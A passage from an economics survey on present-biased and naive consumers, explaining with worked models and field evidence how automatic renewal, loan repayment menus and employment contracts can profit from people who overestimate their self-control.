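If firms compete for buyers, each has to make its contract more attractive to them without losing money. This lowers the flat fee but leaves the price per use unchanged. In the gym example, the fee falls to 1.5, which just covers the firm's loss of 3 on half of all occasions. The naive buyer now has a net gain of 1.5, the same as the sophisticated buyer.

When costs aren't uniformly distributed, the price stays distorted under competition, but naive buyers lose little. With the density c/72, a naive buyer loses about 0.48 to a monopolist, but under competition loses about 0.02 compared with the efficient contract. So in this model, most of the harm from naivety comes from market power.

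### Why contracts renew themselves

Cancelling a contract is an investment good because it takes effort now and saves money later. A simplified version of DellaVigna and Malmendier's three-period renewal model shows how a firm can use this. A buyer signs up in the first period. In the second period, she can cancel, which takes effort worth k. If she doesn't, she pays R in the third period for a renewal that is worth nothing to her and costs the firm nothing.

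The buyer cancels only if the effort of cancelling, k, is below βR, but when she signs, she expects to cancel if k is below β̂R. If k is between the two, she expects to cancel and then doesn't. Suppose R is 20, β is 0.7 and β̂ is 0.75, so that this range runs from 14 to 15, and the firm sets k at 14.5. The firm has to lower the first fee by 14.5 to attract her, because she expects to bear that effort. It then collects 20 when she doesn't cancel, a net gain of 5.5.

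A sophisticated buyer would foresee paying the 20 and demand the same amount off the first fee, so the firm would gain nothing. Knowing that she has some present bias doesn't protect a partly naive buyer, because there is a suitable k whenever β̂ is above β. Any naivety therefore gives the firm a reason to renew the contract by default and to make cancelling difficult. The firm's gain can approach (1 − β)R, so it also wants to move as much of the payment from the first fee to the later one as the difficulty of cancelling allows.

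That limit matters less when the buyer can cancel on any day, because she can keep putting it off. A fully naive member who has stopped using a gym that costs $70 a month wastes about $2.33 a day. If she values the effort of cancelling at k dollars and β = 0.7, she puts it off whenever k is more than 0.7 × (k + 2.33), that is, whenever k is above $5.44. Having to spend half an hour writing and posting a letter could be enough to keep her paying indefinitely.

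### Paying for the gym and staying away

In the main field test, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. At the two larger clubs, a standard monthly contract cost up to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times as much and expired after a year. Visits were free under both. Anyone could instead buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

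The 866 members who took the monthly contract without a subsidy paid about $75 a month over the first six months and came an average of 4.36 times a month, which is $17.27 a visit. With the pass, 80 percent of them would have saved money. Those who joined early enough for their whole membership to appear in the data lost an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they paid. Many of the other monthly members paid less because their employers contributed.

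Some overpayment is consistent with sophistication, since a person might willingly pay extra for free visits as a commitment. But survey evidence suggests that members overestimate how often they will go. In a shopping mall, DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health club users how often they would go in the next month. The average forecast was 9.5 visits, whereas members in the data averaged 4.17. The survey was small and covered different people in a different state. When the researchers asked the same 48 to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred the pass.

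Cancellations are harder to reconcile with sophistication. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, costing the member $187. A fifth of members waited at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member with β = 0.8 who had stopped going would cancel within about five days on average. A naive member with β = 0.7 who still went occasionally would take more than 60 days, as in the data. This assumes that the effort of cancelling varies little from day to day. If it varied much more, the naive member would soon find an easy day to cancel, and the model would no longer fit the data.

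Monthly members pay more than annual members for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to still be members after 14 months. Only the annual contracts expired, so monthly members stayed enrolled at a higher rate even though annual members had attended more often in the early months and would be expected to stay longer. A year later the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

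Simpler explanations cover part of this. Members may have disliked paying by the visit, but the dislike would have to be worth more than $70 to outweigh the few minutes it takes to buy a pass. Staff may have pushed the monthly contract, but 1,566 members whose health insurer had told them they could pay $6 a visit still took the monthly contract and paid $10.31 a visit. Members who overpaid most per visit also tended to take longest to cancel, which suggests a common cause. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this cause need not be present bias, since people who overestimate how efficient they will be next month would make the same choices.

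### What a new card number reveals

Payment records show the same inertia on a much larger scale. When a bank replaces a credit or debit card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used these replacements to study ten large American services. The services lost about 2 percent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8 percent in each of the two months around a replacement.

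Such a drop could mean that people had forgotten the subscription, or that they remembered it but found cancelling too much trouble. Einav and colleagues cannot distinguish the two in these data, so they estimate a separate model for each. If the cause is inattention, subscribers to the average service actively consider renewal in only 18 percent of months, and inertia raises the service's revenue by 87 percent. If the cause is the effort of switching, inertia raises revenue by 120 percent. In the inattention model, the increase ranges from 14 percent to 230 percent across services.

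These figures hold the original group of subscribers fixed, so they would overstate what a firm gains from automatic renewal if some people foresaw their inertia and never signed up.

### Readers who see it coming

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested automatic renewal with a large European newspaper. Over several months in 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall saw an offer for a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. For some, the trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. The subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. For others, the trial ended automatically, and they could continue by clicking a link.

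Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent. Miller and colleagues estimate that it put readers off as much as adding about €4 to the price of the trial. A fully naive reader should be about as willing to take a trial that renews automatically as one that does not, because she is sure she will cancel in time.

Those who did accept often let their subscriptions renew by default. In the months after the trial, readers with the renewing offer were subscribed for 20 to 38 percent more days than the others. More than half of the people still subscribed under automatic renewal didn't visit the site at all in the two weeks after the trial. The difference in days subscribed disappeared after about a year. Over the whole period, including the trial, the renewing offer led 23 percent fewer people to subscribe at any point, and the extra revenue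 it brought the newspaper was no longer statistically significant by the sixteenth month.

From these patterns, Miller and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of readers are inert, with an 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they don't want. Only about 8 percent of the inert readers are naive about their inertia. This is the best evidence against the view that automatic renewal mostly affects people who don't expect to have trouble cancelling. It also shows a weakness of the gym study, which looked only at existing members and so missed people who foresaw the problem and didn't join. Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who took the renewing offer as in the population.

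The 8 percent is still hard to compare with the model's result that any naivety is enough. Miller and colleagues treat each reader as either fully aware or fully unaware of her inertia, because their data can't identify partial awareness. A reader who expects a 50 percent chance of failing to cancel, when the true chance is 85 percent, might turn the offer down, but if she took it, she would still pay for longer than she expected. Some readers may also have refused because they resented the terms. Those who had seen the renewing offer were 7 percent less likely to subscribe even after the trial period, when everyone faced the same contracts.

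### Forgetting and price discrimination

Miller and colleagues find more support for inattention than for other causes of inertia, and Einav and colleagues also suspect that inattention matters more than the effort of switching. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) reports that in surveys, nearly half of those who pay for subscriptions they no longer use blame forgetfulness. It explains the length of free trials without present bias, as a way for the firm to influence how attentive the customer is.

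Forgetting alone doesn't explain the gym members' choices. Someone who knows she forgets things should prefer the annual contract, which expires, but 89 percent of members started with the monthly one. Forgetting also doesn't explain why members expected 9.5 visits and made four. It explains their choices better if people also overestimate their memory. The firm's problem is then almost the same as in the renewal model, because it profits from the gap between how likely the buyer thinks she is to cancel and how likely she actually is. Automatic renewal, and even long delays in cancelling, are therefore weak evidence about β.

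A firm may also use automatic renewal to charge different customers different prices. In Johnen's *Automatic-renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia* (2019), the firm gains from inattentive customers, who pay a high renewal price, but must accept that attentive ones can take the cheap initial period and leave. This seems a plausible explanation of renewal prices, and naivety can also contribute to them.

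Price discrimination explains free gym visits less well. In the standard model, a monopolist that can't tell heavy users from light ones charges heavy users marginal cost for each use and light users more, so nobody pays less than marginal cost. Visits may also be free because one more visit costs the gym too little to be worth charging for. In that case the low price per visit isn't evidence about self-control, and the case for naivety rests on the forecasts, the overpayment and the late cancellations.

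### Credit cards and the failure of competition

Credit card pricing looks like the leisure-good tariff because the card is free or cheap and borrowing is expensive. In the United States, the average interest rate was 23 percent in 2023, and 60 percent of accounts carried a balance from month to month (Liberty Street Economics, *Why Are Credit Card Rates So High?*, 2025). Naivety is only one possible reason for this pricing. Drechsler, Jung and colleagues, in *Credit Card Banking* (2026), find that banks write off about 6 percent of card lending, which explains only a fraction of the gap between card rates and the cost of funds. They attribute part of the rest to a 4.3 percent premium for default risk, and part to very large spending on operations, particularly marketing, which gives banks pricing power. Even after these expenses, card lending returns 6.8 percent on assets, more than four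 times the return for the banking sector as a whole.

High average profits don't fit the 2004 model of competition, in which firms hand back whatever they expect to earn from naive buyers. In the renewal example, competing firms would take the full 20 off the first fee, and the buyer would lose nothing overall. *Procrastination and Competition Failure* (Andre, Heidhues and colleagues, 2026) shows how competition can fail to hand back these profits when buyers also expect to switch to another firm.

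Suppose one internet provider charges $50 a month and another charges $60 but can connect a customer a few days sooner, which is worth $15 to her. If she is naive, she plans to switch to a better offer after a month. She expects the cheaper provider to save her only $10, so she picks the faster one. She then stays for three years and pays $360 more. To win her, the cheaper provider would have to undercut its rival by more than $15 a month. If she knew she would stay for three years, 50 cents a month would be enough. Firms therefore have little reason to lower their prices, and a brief difference between the products can keep prices high permanently.

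Introductory offers make this worse in Andre and colleagues' model. A customer who expects to leave when the free period ends doesn't care what the firm charges afterwards. She also isn't very responsive to a longer free period, because to her it partly postpones the effort of switching. So firms offer a short free period and then charge as much as they can without making her leave. Using an estimate of β from other research and assuming one chance to switch each year, they calculate an average markup about 90 times what it would be with time-consistent customers. The figure is lower if people discount the long run more heavily.

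They also surveyed 3,449 American consumers in May 2025 about their internet, mobile and streaming contracts, and contacted them again two months later. By then, respondents had made only 39 percent of the switches they had planned. Most of the procrastinators would have declined a cheap service that switched them immediately and without effort, which makes sense only if they expected to switch on their own. In Gravert's Danish study of electricity contracts, 9 to 36 percent of consumers, depending on the treatment, planned to switch within three months, but only 3 to 4 percent did.

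The consumers in the survey look far more naive than the newspaper's readers, but they already had a contract, which continued unless they acted. The readers were deciding whether to accept an offer that stated its renewal terms, and could protect themselves by doing nothing. Some of the consumers may also have had good reasons to abandon their plans, such as a better offer from their current provider.

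Andre and colleagues note that thousands of American banks issued credit cards in the 1980s, but interest rates stayed high. In their account, customers expected to repay or move the balance soon, so they gave more attention to which offer arrived in the post than to the interest rate. That would give banks good reason to spend heavily on marketing, as Drechsler and colleagues find they do now, but banks would have the same reason if customers just didn't compare cards.

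## Loans and overborrowing

A lender who can set a full repayment schedule has more freedom than a gym that sets only a fee and a price per visit. Like the lender in the first section's example, it can offer a naive borrower a cheap option that she plans to take and an expensive one that she ends up taking. The planned option needs an immediate cost and a later benefit, so that it looks attractive in advance but not when she has to choose. Because nobody takes this option, the lender can make it so generous that it would lose money on it.

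### Menus that sort customers by naivety

A firm can use such menus even if it doesn't know which customers are naive. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) studies a monopolist whose customers' tastes will all change in the same way after they sign. The customers differ only in θ, the probability they give to their tastes staying the same. A sophisticated customer has θ = 0 and a fully naive one has θ = 1.

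In their example, a visitor arrives at a casino wanting to play a slot machine once, for which she would pay up to $6. Once she has started, she would pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99. A fully naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to stop after the free game, and then buys the other ten. A sophisticated visitor foresees that she would buy them too, so she chooses the standard price, at which she will stop after one game. The casino earns $49.99 from the naive visitor and $6 from the sophisticated one without having to find out which type each visitor is.

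Some partly naive visitors take the promotion and others decline it. If the extra games are worth nothing to a visitor when she arrives, she values the promotion at 6 − 49.99(1 − θ), so she takes it only if she is at least 88 percent sure that she will stop after one game.

Eliaz and Spiegler find that when customers span the full range of naivety, the fairly sophisticated ones get the same contract, which commits them to the choice that is efficient by their preferences at signing. The more naive ones get exploitative contracts, and the firm earns more from a customer the more naive she is. The firm has no reason to turn away less profitable customers, because serving the sophisticated ones doesn't reduce what it earns from the naive ones. In standard models, a monopolist may turn such customers away so that it can charge others more. In some settings the firm can produce its best menu with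 a three-part tariff, such as a fee, a free allowance and a price for use beyond it, but not with a two-part tariff like the gym's.

### Good terms for fast repayment

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, apply the same device to credit. A borrower receives c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying an amount x costs her k(x) in utility, and each extra dollar hurts more than the one before. When she signs, the loan is worth

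c − k(q) − k(r)

to her. On the first repayment date, she picks the schedule with the lowest value of

k(q) + βk(r),

although she had expected to use β̂ in place of β. Lenders compete, know both β and β̂, and can themselves borrow at an interest rate of zero. Nobody defaults.

A sophisticated borrower gets a single repayment schedule that she can't change. She borrows until the disutility of repaying one more unit in either period equals the benefit of borrowing it. If the disutility of repaying x is k(x) = x²/2, she borrows 2 and repays 1 in each period, for a net gain of 1.

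For a naive borrower, the lender adds a planned schedule that puts the whole repayment, q̂, in period 1. When she signs, paying early seems no worse to her than paying late, but when period 1 comes she would much rather wait. The lender can therefore set a chosen schedule that costs her a lot in total, as long as it feels no worse on the day:

k(q) + βk(r) = k(q̂).

When she signs, she expects to pay q̂, so she thinks the loan will cost her only k(q) + βk(r). Competing lenders offer the loan that looks best to her among those that cover their costs, so they maximise q + r − k(q) − βk(r). At the solution, k′(q) = 1 and k′(r) = 1/β, where k′ is the cost of repaying one more unit. The table shows the result when k(x) = x²/2.

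| | Sophisticated, any β | Naive, β = 0.8 | Naive, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Expects to repay | 1, then 1 | 1.5, then 0 | 1.73, then 0 |
| Repays | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1.25 | 1, then 2 |
| Expected net gain | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Actual net gain | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the borrower postpones 0.5 of her first payment and pays 1.25 for it later. The lender either doesn't let her postpone a smaller amount or charges too much for her to want to. If a slightly naive borrower could postpone a little for a small fee, she would make only a small mistake.

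Heidhues and Kőszegi saw the same pattern in American lending of the time. Credit cards charged no interest if customers repaid everything within a month, but charged interest on all their purchases if they left even $1 unpaid. Many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records, began with low payments that soon rose beyond what most borrowers could afford. Borrowers then had to refinance, and 54.5 percent of these mortgages carried a penalty for early repayment. Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that the model doesn't convincingly explain why ordinary mortgages were so much simpler. They suggest that borrowers with good credit had too many other sources of money for such terms to work on them.

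### Why slight naivety is enough

As in the first section's example, the result is the same for any β̂ above β, so a borrower's losses jump as soon as β̂ exceeds β. A borrower with β = 0.5 loses half of what a sophisticated borrower would gain, even if she expects her β to be 0.51.

The jump occurs because the lender offers two very different repayment schedules and sets their terms so that the borrower is almost indifferent between them on the repayment date. A tiny error about her future preferences can therefore lead her to expect to choose one schedule and then choose the other. In advance, she strongly prefers the schedule she expects to choose, so the error harms her substantially. A borrower with β = 1 who makes a similar error loses nothing in this model, because the schedule she prefers on the day is also best by her long-run preferences.

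The size of the jump depends on the form of her beliefs. In the basic model, she is certain of one slightly wrong value of β. Heidhues and Kőszegi also let her be unsure, and find that her loss depends on the probability she puts on having more self-control than she does. If her beliefs are spread evenly around the true value of 0.5, this probability is one half, and in the example her loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. If she is 90 percent sure of her true β and gives a 10 percent chance to having no bias at all, as one of Eliaz and Spiegler's partly naive customers might, she loses only about 0.001. She loses nothing by underestimating her self-control, because a lender can't profit from that mistake.

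Slight naivety can cause a large loss, but it doesn't always. In the example, a borrower whose β is 0.8 loses only 3 percent of her gain, even if she is certain of the wrong value of β.

### Borrowing too much for later consumption

Present bias alone would not make someone take out too large a mortgage, because the paperwork is tedious now and most of the pleasure of a new house comes later. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore assume that the borrower has no extra desire for the money when she signs. In their model, she still borrows too much because she misjudges what the loan will cost her.

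In the example with β = 0.5, she borrows 3 instead of 2. Repaying the last unit in period 2 lowers her utility by 2, twice what the unit is worth to her. But she expects to repay early, and under that plan the extra unit adds only 1 to her utility loss from repayment. Borrowing more therefore seems worthwhile to her until the actual utility loss from another unit is 1/β times its value.

The result changes somewhat if lenders know β̂ but can't observe β. Sophisticated and naive borrowers with the same expectations then sign the same contract. The lender loses money on the sophisticated borrowers, who repay quickly, and recovers it from the naive ones, who repay late. This fits the evidence Heidhues and Kőszegi cite that card companies did no better than break even on customers who paid in full each month, whom some in the industry called "freeloaders".

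### A contract over three periods

In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) extend this model to contracts of any length. They start with a fully naive consumer who has an income of 1 to spend over three periods. Her β is 1/2, her δ is 1, the interest rate is zero, and her utility from consuming c is √c. Unlike the borrower above, she also wants to consume too much in the period when she signs.

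If lenders could offer only fixed contracts, she would choose to consume 2/3 in the first period and 1/6 in each of the others. At signing, she values this at √(2/3) + ½(√(1/6) + √(1/6)), or about 1.22.

A lender can do much better with a menu. It gives her 8/27 in the first period and lets her choose between two options in the second:

| | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value as she expects it | Value on the day |
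|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned option | 0 | 50/27 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Chosen option | 8/27 | 7/81 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

She expects to wait for the 50/27, so at signing she values the contract at √(8/27) + ½√(50/27), again about 1.22. In the second period, she discounts the 50/27 by half and takes the chosen option instead. The lender pays out 55/81 in total and keeps 26/81, or about 0.32 of her income. If she had waited as planned, the lender would have paid out more than twice her income.

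Competition removes this profit. Gottlieb and Zhang's general solution implies that the naive consumer then consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 of her income in the three periods, which is worth 1.67 by her long-run preferences. Equal thirds would be worth 1.73 and the fixed contract 1.63. The naive consumer is therefore better off than a sophisticated one, who would sign the fixed contract and spend two-thirds of her income at once. The large reward for waiting persuades the naive consumer to leave more for later.

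### Why the loss shrinks in a longer contract

In a longer contract, the lender offers a similar choice in every period. Under the planned option, the consumer would cut her consumption now and have plenty at the end. Under the chosen option, she delays the cut until the next period. Each self delays it and expects the next self to make it, so her consumption stays smooth until the last period, when she can no longer delay.

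Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the actual consumption of a borrower with naive present bias matches that of a time-consistent person who undervalues only the last period, by the factor β. The last period matters less as the contract gets longer, which gives their main theorem that the welfare loss from naive present bias approaches zero.

The table shows how much of the best possible long-run utility each consumer loses when lenders compete. The figures are for β = 1/2, δ = 0.9, square-root utility and an interest rate that exactly offsets the consumer's long-run discounting.

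| Number of periods | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

The sophisticated consumer's loss doesn't vanish, because she spends too much in the first period, which always matters.

The original theorem assumed that δ is below 1 and that utility has an upper limit. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, point out that the model may have no equilibrium under such a limit. The lender relies on promising a very attractive future, and the limit may leave it unable to promise enough. Some lender could then always profit by moving more of the promised consumption into the future. The theorem holds whenever an equilibrium exists. One always exists if utility has no upper limit, as with square-root utility, the consumer's income has a finite present value, and the highest utility a time-consistent person could get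 from it is also finite.

The theorem also assumes that lenders know the consumer's β and that she can't deal with several lenders at once, and these assumptions matter more in practice. Lenders needn't know how naive she is. But if they don't know β, a less biased consumer could sign a contract meant for a more biased one and then take the planned option, at the lender's expense. To prevent this, lenders leave the more biased consumers with too little saving, and this loss persists however long the contract is.

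The result for loans doesn't carry over to work. When a contract specifies effort, the option a naive worker plans to take is to do all the remaining work in the next period, but when that period comes, she puts some of it off again. She therefore spreads her effort like someone who discounts every period by βδ, so a longer contract doesn't protect her.

A monopoly lender's contract also becomes efficient as it gets longer, but the consumer ends up worse off than if she had refused it. The lender keeps the gains from her mistake, so a regulator might still object to how the two sides share the surplus.

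Gottlieb and Zhang offer two readings of the theorem. If the model describes credit markets well, present bias gives little reason to regulate long exclusive contracts. If naive borrowers do suffer large losses in such markets, the usual models leave something out. The second seems more plausible because the result depends on a consumer who never learns. In a 30-period contract, she must still believe after more than twenty failures that she will make the cut next time. She must also trust a lender to honour promises worth far more than her income.

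### Borrowers whose patience varies

Penalties for late repayment may have nothing to do with present bias. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), the borrower's discount factor varies at random from period to period, and only she can observe it. She makes a plan for each level of patience and always follows it, so her preferences are time-consistent.

A person whose discount factor varies can appear to change her mind. In one example, her discount factor is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. When she compares two future dates, she uses the average, 0.525, so she prefers 100 units of utility at the later date to 50 at the earlier one. When the earlier date arrives, she takes the 50 if her discount factor is 0.4.

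Even if she knows these probabilities, competing lenders give her worse terms when she consumes early. At signing, she values later consumption most in the cases where she turns out to be patient, so she wants to receive more in those cases. But the lender can't see how patient she is, and she would always claim to be patient if the claim alone got her more. The contract therefore gives a higher total to a borrower who waits than to one who takes the money early.

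In a three-period example, the borrower's income is worth 3, the interest rate is 50 percent a period, and her discount factor in the second period is equally likely to be 0.5 (impatient) or 1 (patient). Her remaining consumption, valued at the lender's interest rate, is worth 3.57 if she is patient and 3.10, or 13 percent less, if she is impatient. With ten possible discount factors instead of two, the terms change gradually, so a slightly less patient borrower pays only a slightly higher price.

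Chatterjee and Garrett's result contradicts Heidhues and Kőszegi, who argued that rational borrowers would get roughly the opposite contract. In their example, a borrower doesn't know at signing how hard early repayment will be, and the lender offers her a loan that is expensive if she repays early but free to reschedule. The results differ because Chatterjee and Garrett's borrower is uncertain about her patience instead.

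They also find that consumption tends to come too late. To keep an impatient borrower from taking the better terms, the lender delays a patient borrower's consumption more than the patient borrower would like. If a borrower's beliefs are correct, a regulator can't improve the outcome, because the contract already gives her the highest expected utility possible when lenders must break even and can't observe her patience, and a regulator would face the same limits. A late-repayment penalty therefore doesn't by itself show that banning it would help consumers.

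When the borrower overestimates her patience, the two theories can predict almost the same behaviour but use different standards to evaluate it. The fully naive consumer in Gottlieb and Zhang's model is a limiting case of the consumer in Chatterjee and Garrett's. Gottlieb and Zhang judge her consumption by her long-run preferences and find it nearly efficient in a long contract, whereas Chatterjee and Garrett judge it by the impatience she actually shows in each period and find that it comes too late.

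### What evidence could separate the explanations

Comparing borrowers' forecasts with their behaviour could rule out correct beliefs, but it couldn't establish present bias. A borrower with correct beliefs about her varying patience takes the expensive option about as often as she expects to, while a naive present-biased borrower takes it more often than she expects. Someone who overestimates her patience would also do so, even without present bias.

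Repeated choices by the same borrower are also informative. A borrower whose patience varies at random should sometimes repay early and sometimes late, while one with a constant β should postpone every time she faces the same choice. Changes in her income could hide this second pattern. Willingness to pay for a commitment would be evidence against the time-consistent explanation, but unwillingness would be only weak evidence for it, since fully naive borrowers don't want a commitment either.

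The contracts themselves are weaker evidence of naivety. A large penalty for a small delay fits naivety better than correct beliefs if patience varies gradually across borrowers. But a lender who faces only two kinds of borrower might set a large penalty whether or not the borrowers are naive.

### Plans to pay down credit card debt

Kuchler and Pagel (2019), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, compared how much debt people planned to repay with how much they repaid. They studied 516 American users of ReadyForZero, a free online service for managing debt, between 2009 and 2012. On average, the users had $13,808 in credit card debt and took home $3,778 a month. When they joined, they stated how much debt they wanted to pay off each month. Over the first 90 days, they planned to pay off $2,482 on average and paid off $734.

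Kuchler and Pagel measured each user's impatience by how much more she spent on things like restaurant meals and groceries in the week after payday. They left out weeks when she couldn't have afforded the same spending before she was paid. The average increase was 6.1 percent. They used a β-δ model to separate sophisticated users from naive ones. In the model, a sophisticated person spends more evenly between paydays when she has more money available, because she expects her future self to waste less of what she leaves. A naive person doesn't make this adjustment. By this test, about half of the users were sophisticated.

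For each extra dollar that they planned to pay off in the first 90 days, naive users paid off 18 cents and sophisticated users 55 cents. Over 180 days, the figures were 13 and 52 cents. Among sophisticated users, those who were more impatient also paid off less. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of impatience raised their repayment by $623 over 90 days. The effect of impatience was unclear among naive users.

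Kuchler and Pagel argue that lost income, general optimism and poor financial knowledge can't explain why spending after payday predicts who keeps to a plan. That link is good evidence that present bias contributes to the shortfall. The classification is noisy because many users were close to the dividing line, but random errors would normally make the two groups look more alike. A larger difficulty is that sophisticated users also fell well short, although in theory they should have predicted their repayments correctly. Kuchler and Pagel suggest that some stated what they hoped to repay rather than what they expected to. If so, the gap between plan and repayment overstates naivety. The users had chosen to join a debt service, so their average shortfall may not apply to other borrowers.

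Other studies support parts of the theory. Meier and Sprenger found that people who showed more present bias in experiments had more credit card debt. As Heidhues and Kőszegi report, Shui and Ausubel found that consumers give a card's introductory interest rate too much weight relative to how long the rate lasts, which suggests that they borrow for longer than they expect. Skiba and Tobacman found that most payday borrowers eventually default on a loan, but only after paying a lot to keep it going. In their calculations, nothing but partly naive present bias could explain why these borrowers waited so long to default.

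## Employment contracts: exploitation and workplace discipline

An employer can profit from a naive worker much as a lender profits from a naive borrower. The simplest way is to set a lenient penalty for delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that an employer who doesn't need the work done can use such a penalty to take unlimited sums from a procrastinator.

In the earlier example, a naive worker with β = 0.8 faces a job that takes 10 units of effort. Suppose her contract pays a fixed 10 and charges her 2 for each day until she finishes. When she signs, she expects to do the job on the first day and pay nothing, so the 10 seems to cover her effort. But as before, a charge of 2 a day is too small to stop her from putting the job off, so the total she pays grows for as long as the contract lasts. A daily charge above 2.5 would earn the employer nothing, because she would do the job at once.

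In practice the worker can quit or run out of money. O'Donoghue and Rabin also argued that employers who care about their reputation would avoid contracts that workers come to regret.

### Planning to work hard and working less

Laibson studies a job in which effort e costs the worker e²/2 and produces output worth e, as in the first section, and pay comes one period later. A single employer faces a fully naive worker with β = 0.8. Her maximum effort is 1, and refusing the job is worth 0.3 to her.

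The employer's planned option is an effort of 1 for pay of 0.8. This is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to her when she signs, just enough to attract her. When the work begins, it feels like only 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.14. The employer also lets her do less for less pay, as long as this feels no worse on the day:

0.8w − e²/2 = 0.14.

The employer's profit, e − w, is highest when e is 0.8 and w is 0.575. The worker takes this option and ends up with 0.575 − 0.32 = 0.255, less than the 0.3 she turned down. The employer earns 0.225, compared with 0.2 from a worker who carries out her plan.

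The loss can be much larger if she can imagine working much harder. If z is the value of refusing and ē is the most effort she can make, her chosen option pays

z + β/2 − ½(1/β − 1)ē².

The employer always sets the planned effort at the maximum, because the more effort the worker plans, the more pay she will give up to escape it. The table also includes a case in which the worker's maximum effort is 2 and a case in which employers compete.

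| | Planned option | Chosen option | Expected net gain | Actual net gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, maximum effort 1 | Effort 1, pay 0.8 | Effort 0.8, pay 0.575 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.225 |
| One employer, maximum effort 2 | Effort 2, pay 2.3 | Effort 0.8, pay 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.6 |
| Competing employers, maximum effort 1 | Effort 1, pay 1.025 | Effort 0.8, pay 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.48 | 0 |

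Under competition, the worker receives the full value of her output, but the misleading offer remains. If refusing were worth 0.5 to her, she would still sign because she would expect 0.525, but she would get 0.48.

The single employer's scheme works only if the worker can't leave once she has started, because on the day, staying feels worth 0.14 to her, while her alternative of 0.3 would feel worth 0.24. Laibson assumes that her choice binds her for one period, as the trouble of changing jobs might.

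### Careers that never begin

A long employment relationship lets the employer exploit even a worker who can quit at any time. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2016), in *Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents are Present Biased*, model an employer who offers a career with an unpleasant first stage and high rewards afterwards. The worker always plans to start this career in the next period.

For example, suppose a worker's alternative is worth 10 units a year and her job creates a surplus of 1 unit a year. Her β is 0.8 and her δ is 0.9. The employer offers her one very hard year, followed by 11 units every year after that. When the hard year arrives, the later gains of 1 unit a year are worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units to her, so the employer makes that year 7.2 units worse than her alternative, which leaves her indifferent between starting the career and quitting.

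A year in advance, β applies to both the hard year and the gains, so the career seems worth 0.72 × (9 − 7.2), or about 1.3. She therefore accepts a year worth only 8.7 to start the career next year. Next year she faces the same choice, puts off the hard year again, and accepts another year worth 8.7. She can leave at any time, but she stays for a reward that the employer never has to pay.

In this model, anything that makes the promised career more valuable lowers what the worker actually gets. A promise is credible only if the employer would rather keep it than dismiss her, so higher firing costs let the employer promise more. If they made a promise of 12 units a year credible, she would accept a year worth about 7.4. *When Protection Becomes Exploitation* (Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, focuses on firing costs and concludes that employment protection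 laws can harm naive workers. In that version, the career has an unattractive entry phase and an even less attractive middle stage before the high rewards. Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues (2023) explain in the working paper that workers who reach the middle stage switch to another career path with more immediate rewards.

In the 2016 model, neither partial awareness of her present bias nor learning about it helps the worker, unless she learns its exact degree (β). She does better as she gets older, because fewer years of promised rewards remain. Younger workers therefore work at least as hard as older ones for less pay. This pattern resembles actual earnings over a career, though Englmaier and colleagues note that trying to build a reputation would also lead young workers to work too hard.

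In one survey, fewer than half of young men and women entered the occupations they had expected. Hoffman and Burks's study of a trucking firm found that many drivers overestimated their future productivity and corrected their beliefs only slowly, and that those who overestimated more were less likely to quit. Both findings suggest that misplaced hopes can keep people in a job, but ordinary optimism would explain them just as well as present bias.

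The result also depends on whether the employer can commit to a long contract. Fahn and Seibel (2022), in *Present bias in the labor market*, study firms that can't commit and workers whose effort raises their chance of a future benefit. In that setting, naive workers are better off than sophisticated or time-consistent ones.

### Work that piles up

Englmaier and colleagues consider jobs in which each period's work is separate. If a worker has a fixed amount to do over the whole contract, she can also postpone the work itself. This is why, as Gottlieb and Zhang found, a longer contract doesn't protect a naive worker the way it protects a naive borrower.

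At each date, she does a little and expects to finish the rest in one burst next period. Let c(e) be the cost of effort and ê the size of the burst. With δ = 1, she is willing to postpone if

c(eₜ) + βc(êₜ₊₁) ≤ c(êₜ).

The next period's burst is open to the same substitution, which brings in another β. Repeating this to the end of the contract, she signs as if the whole job cost

c(e₁) + βc(e₂) + β²c(e₃) + …

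In a loan, the large reward she expects always comes at the end, so each self discounts it by β only once. Here the burst always comes in the next period, so the factors of β multiply.

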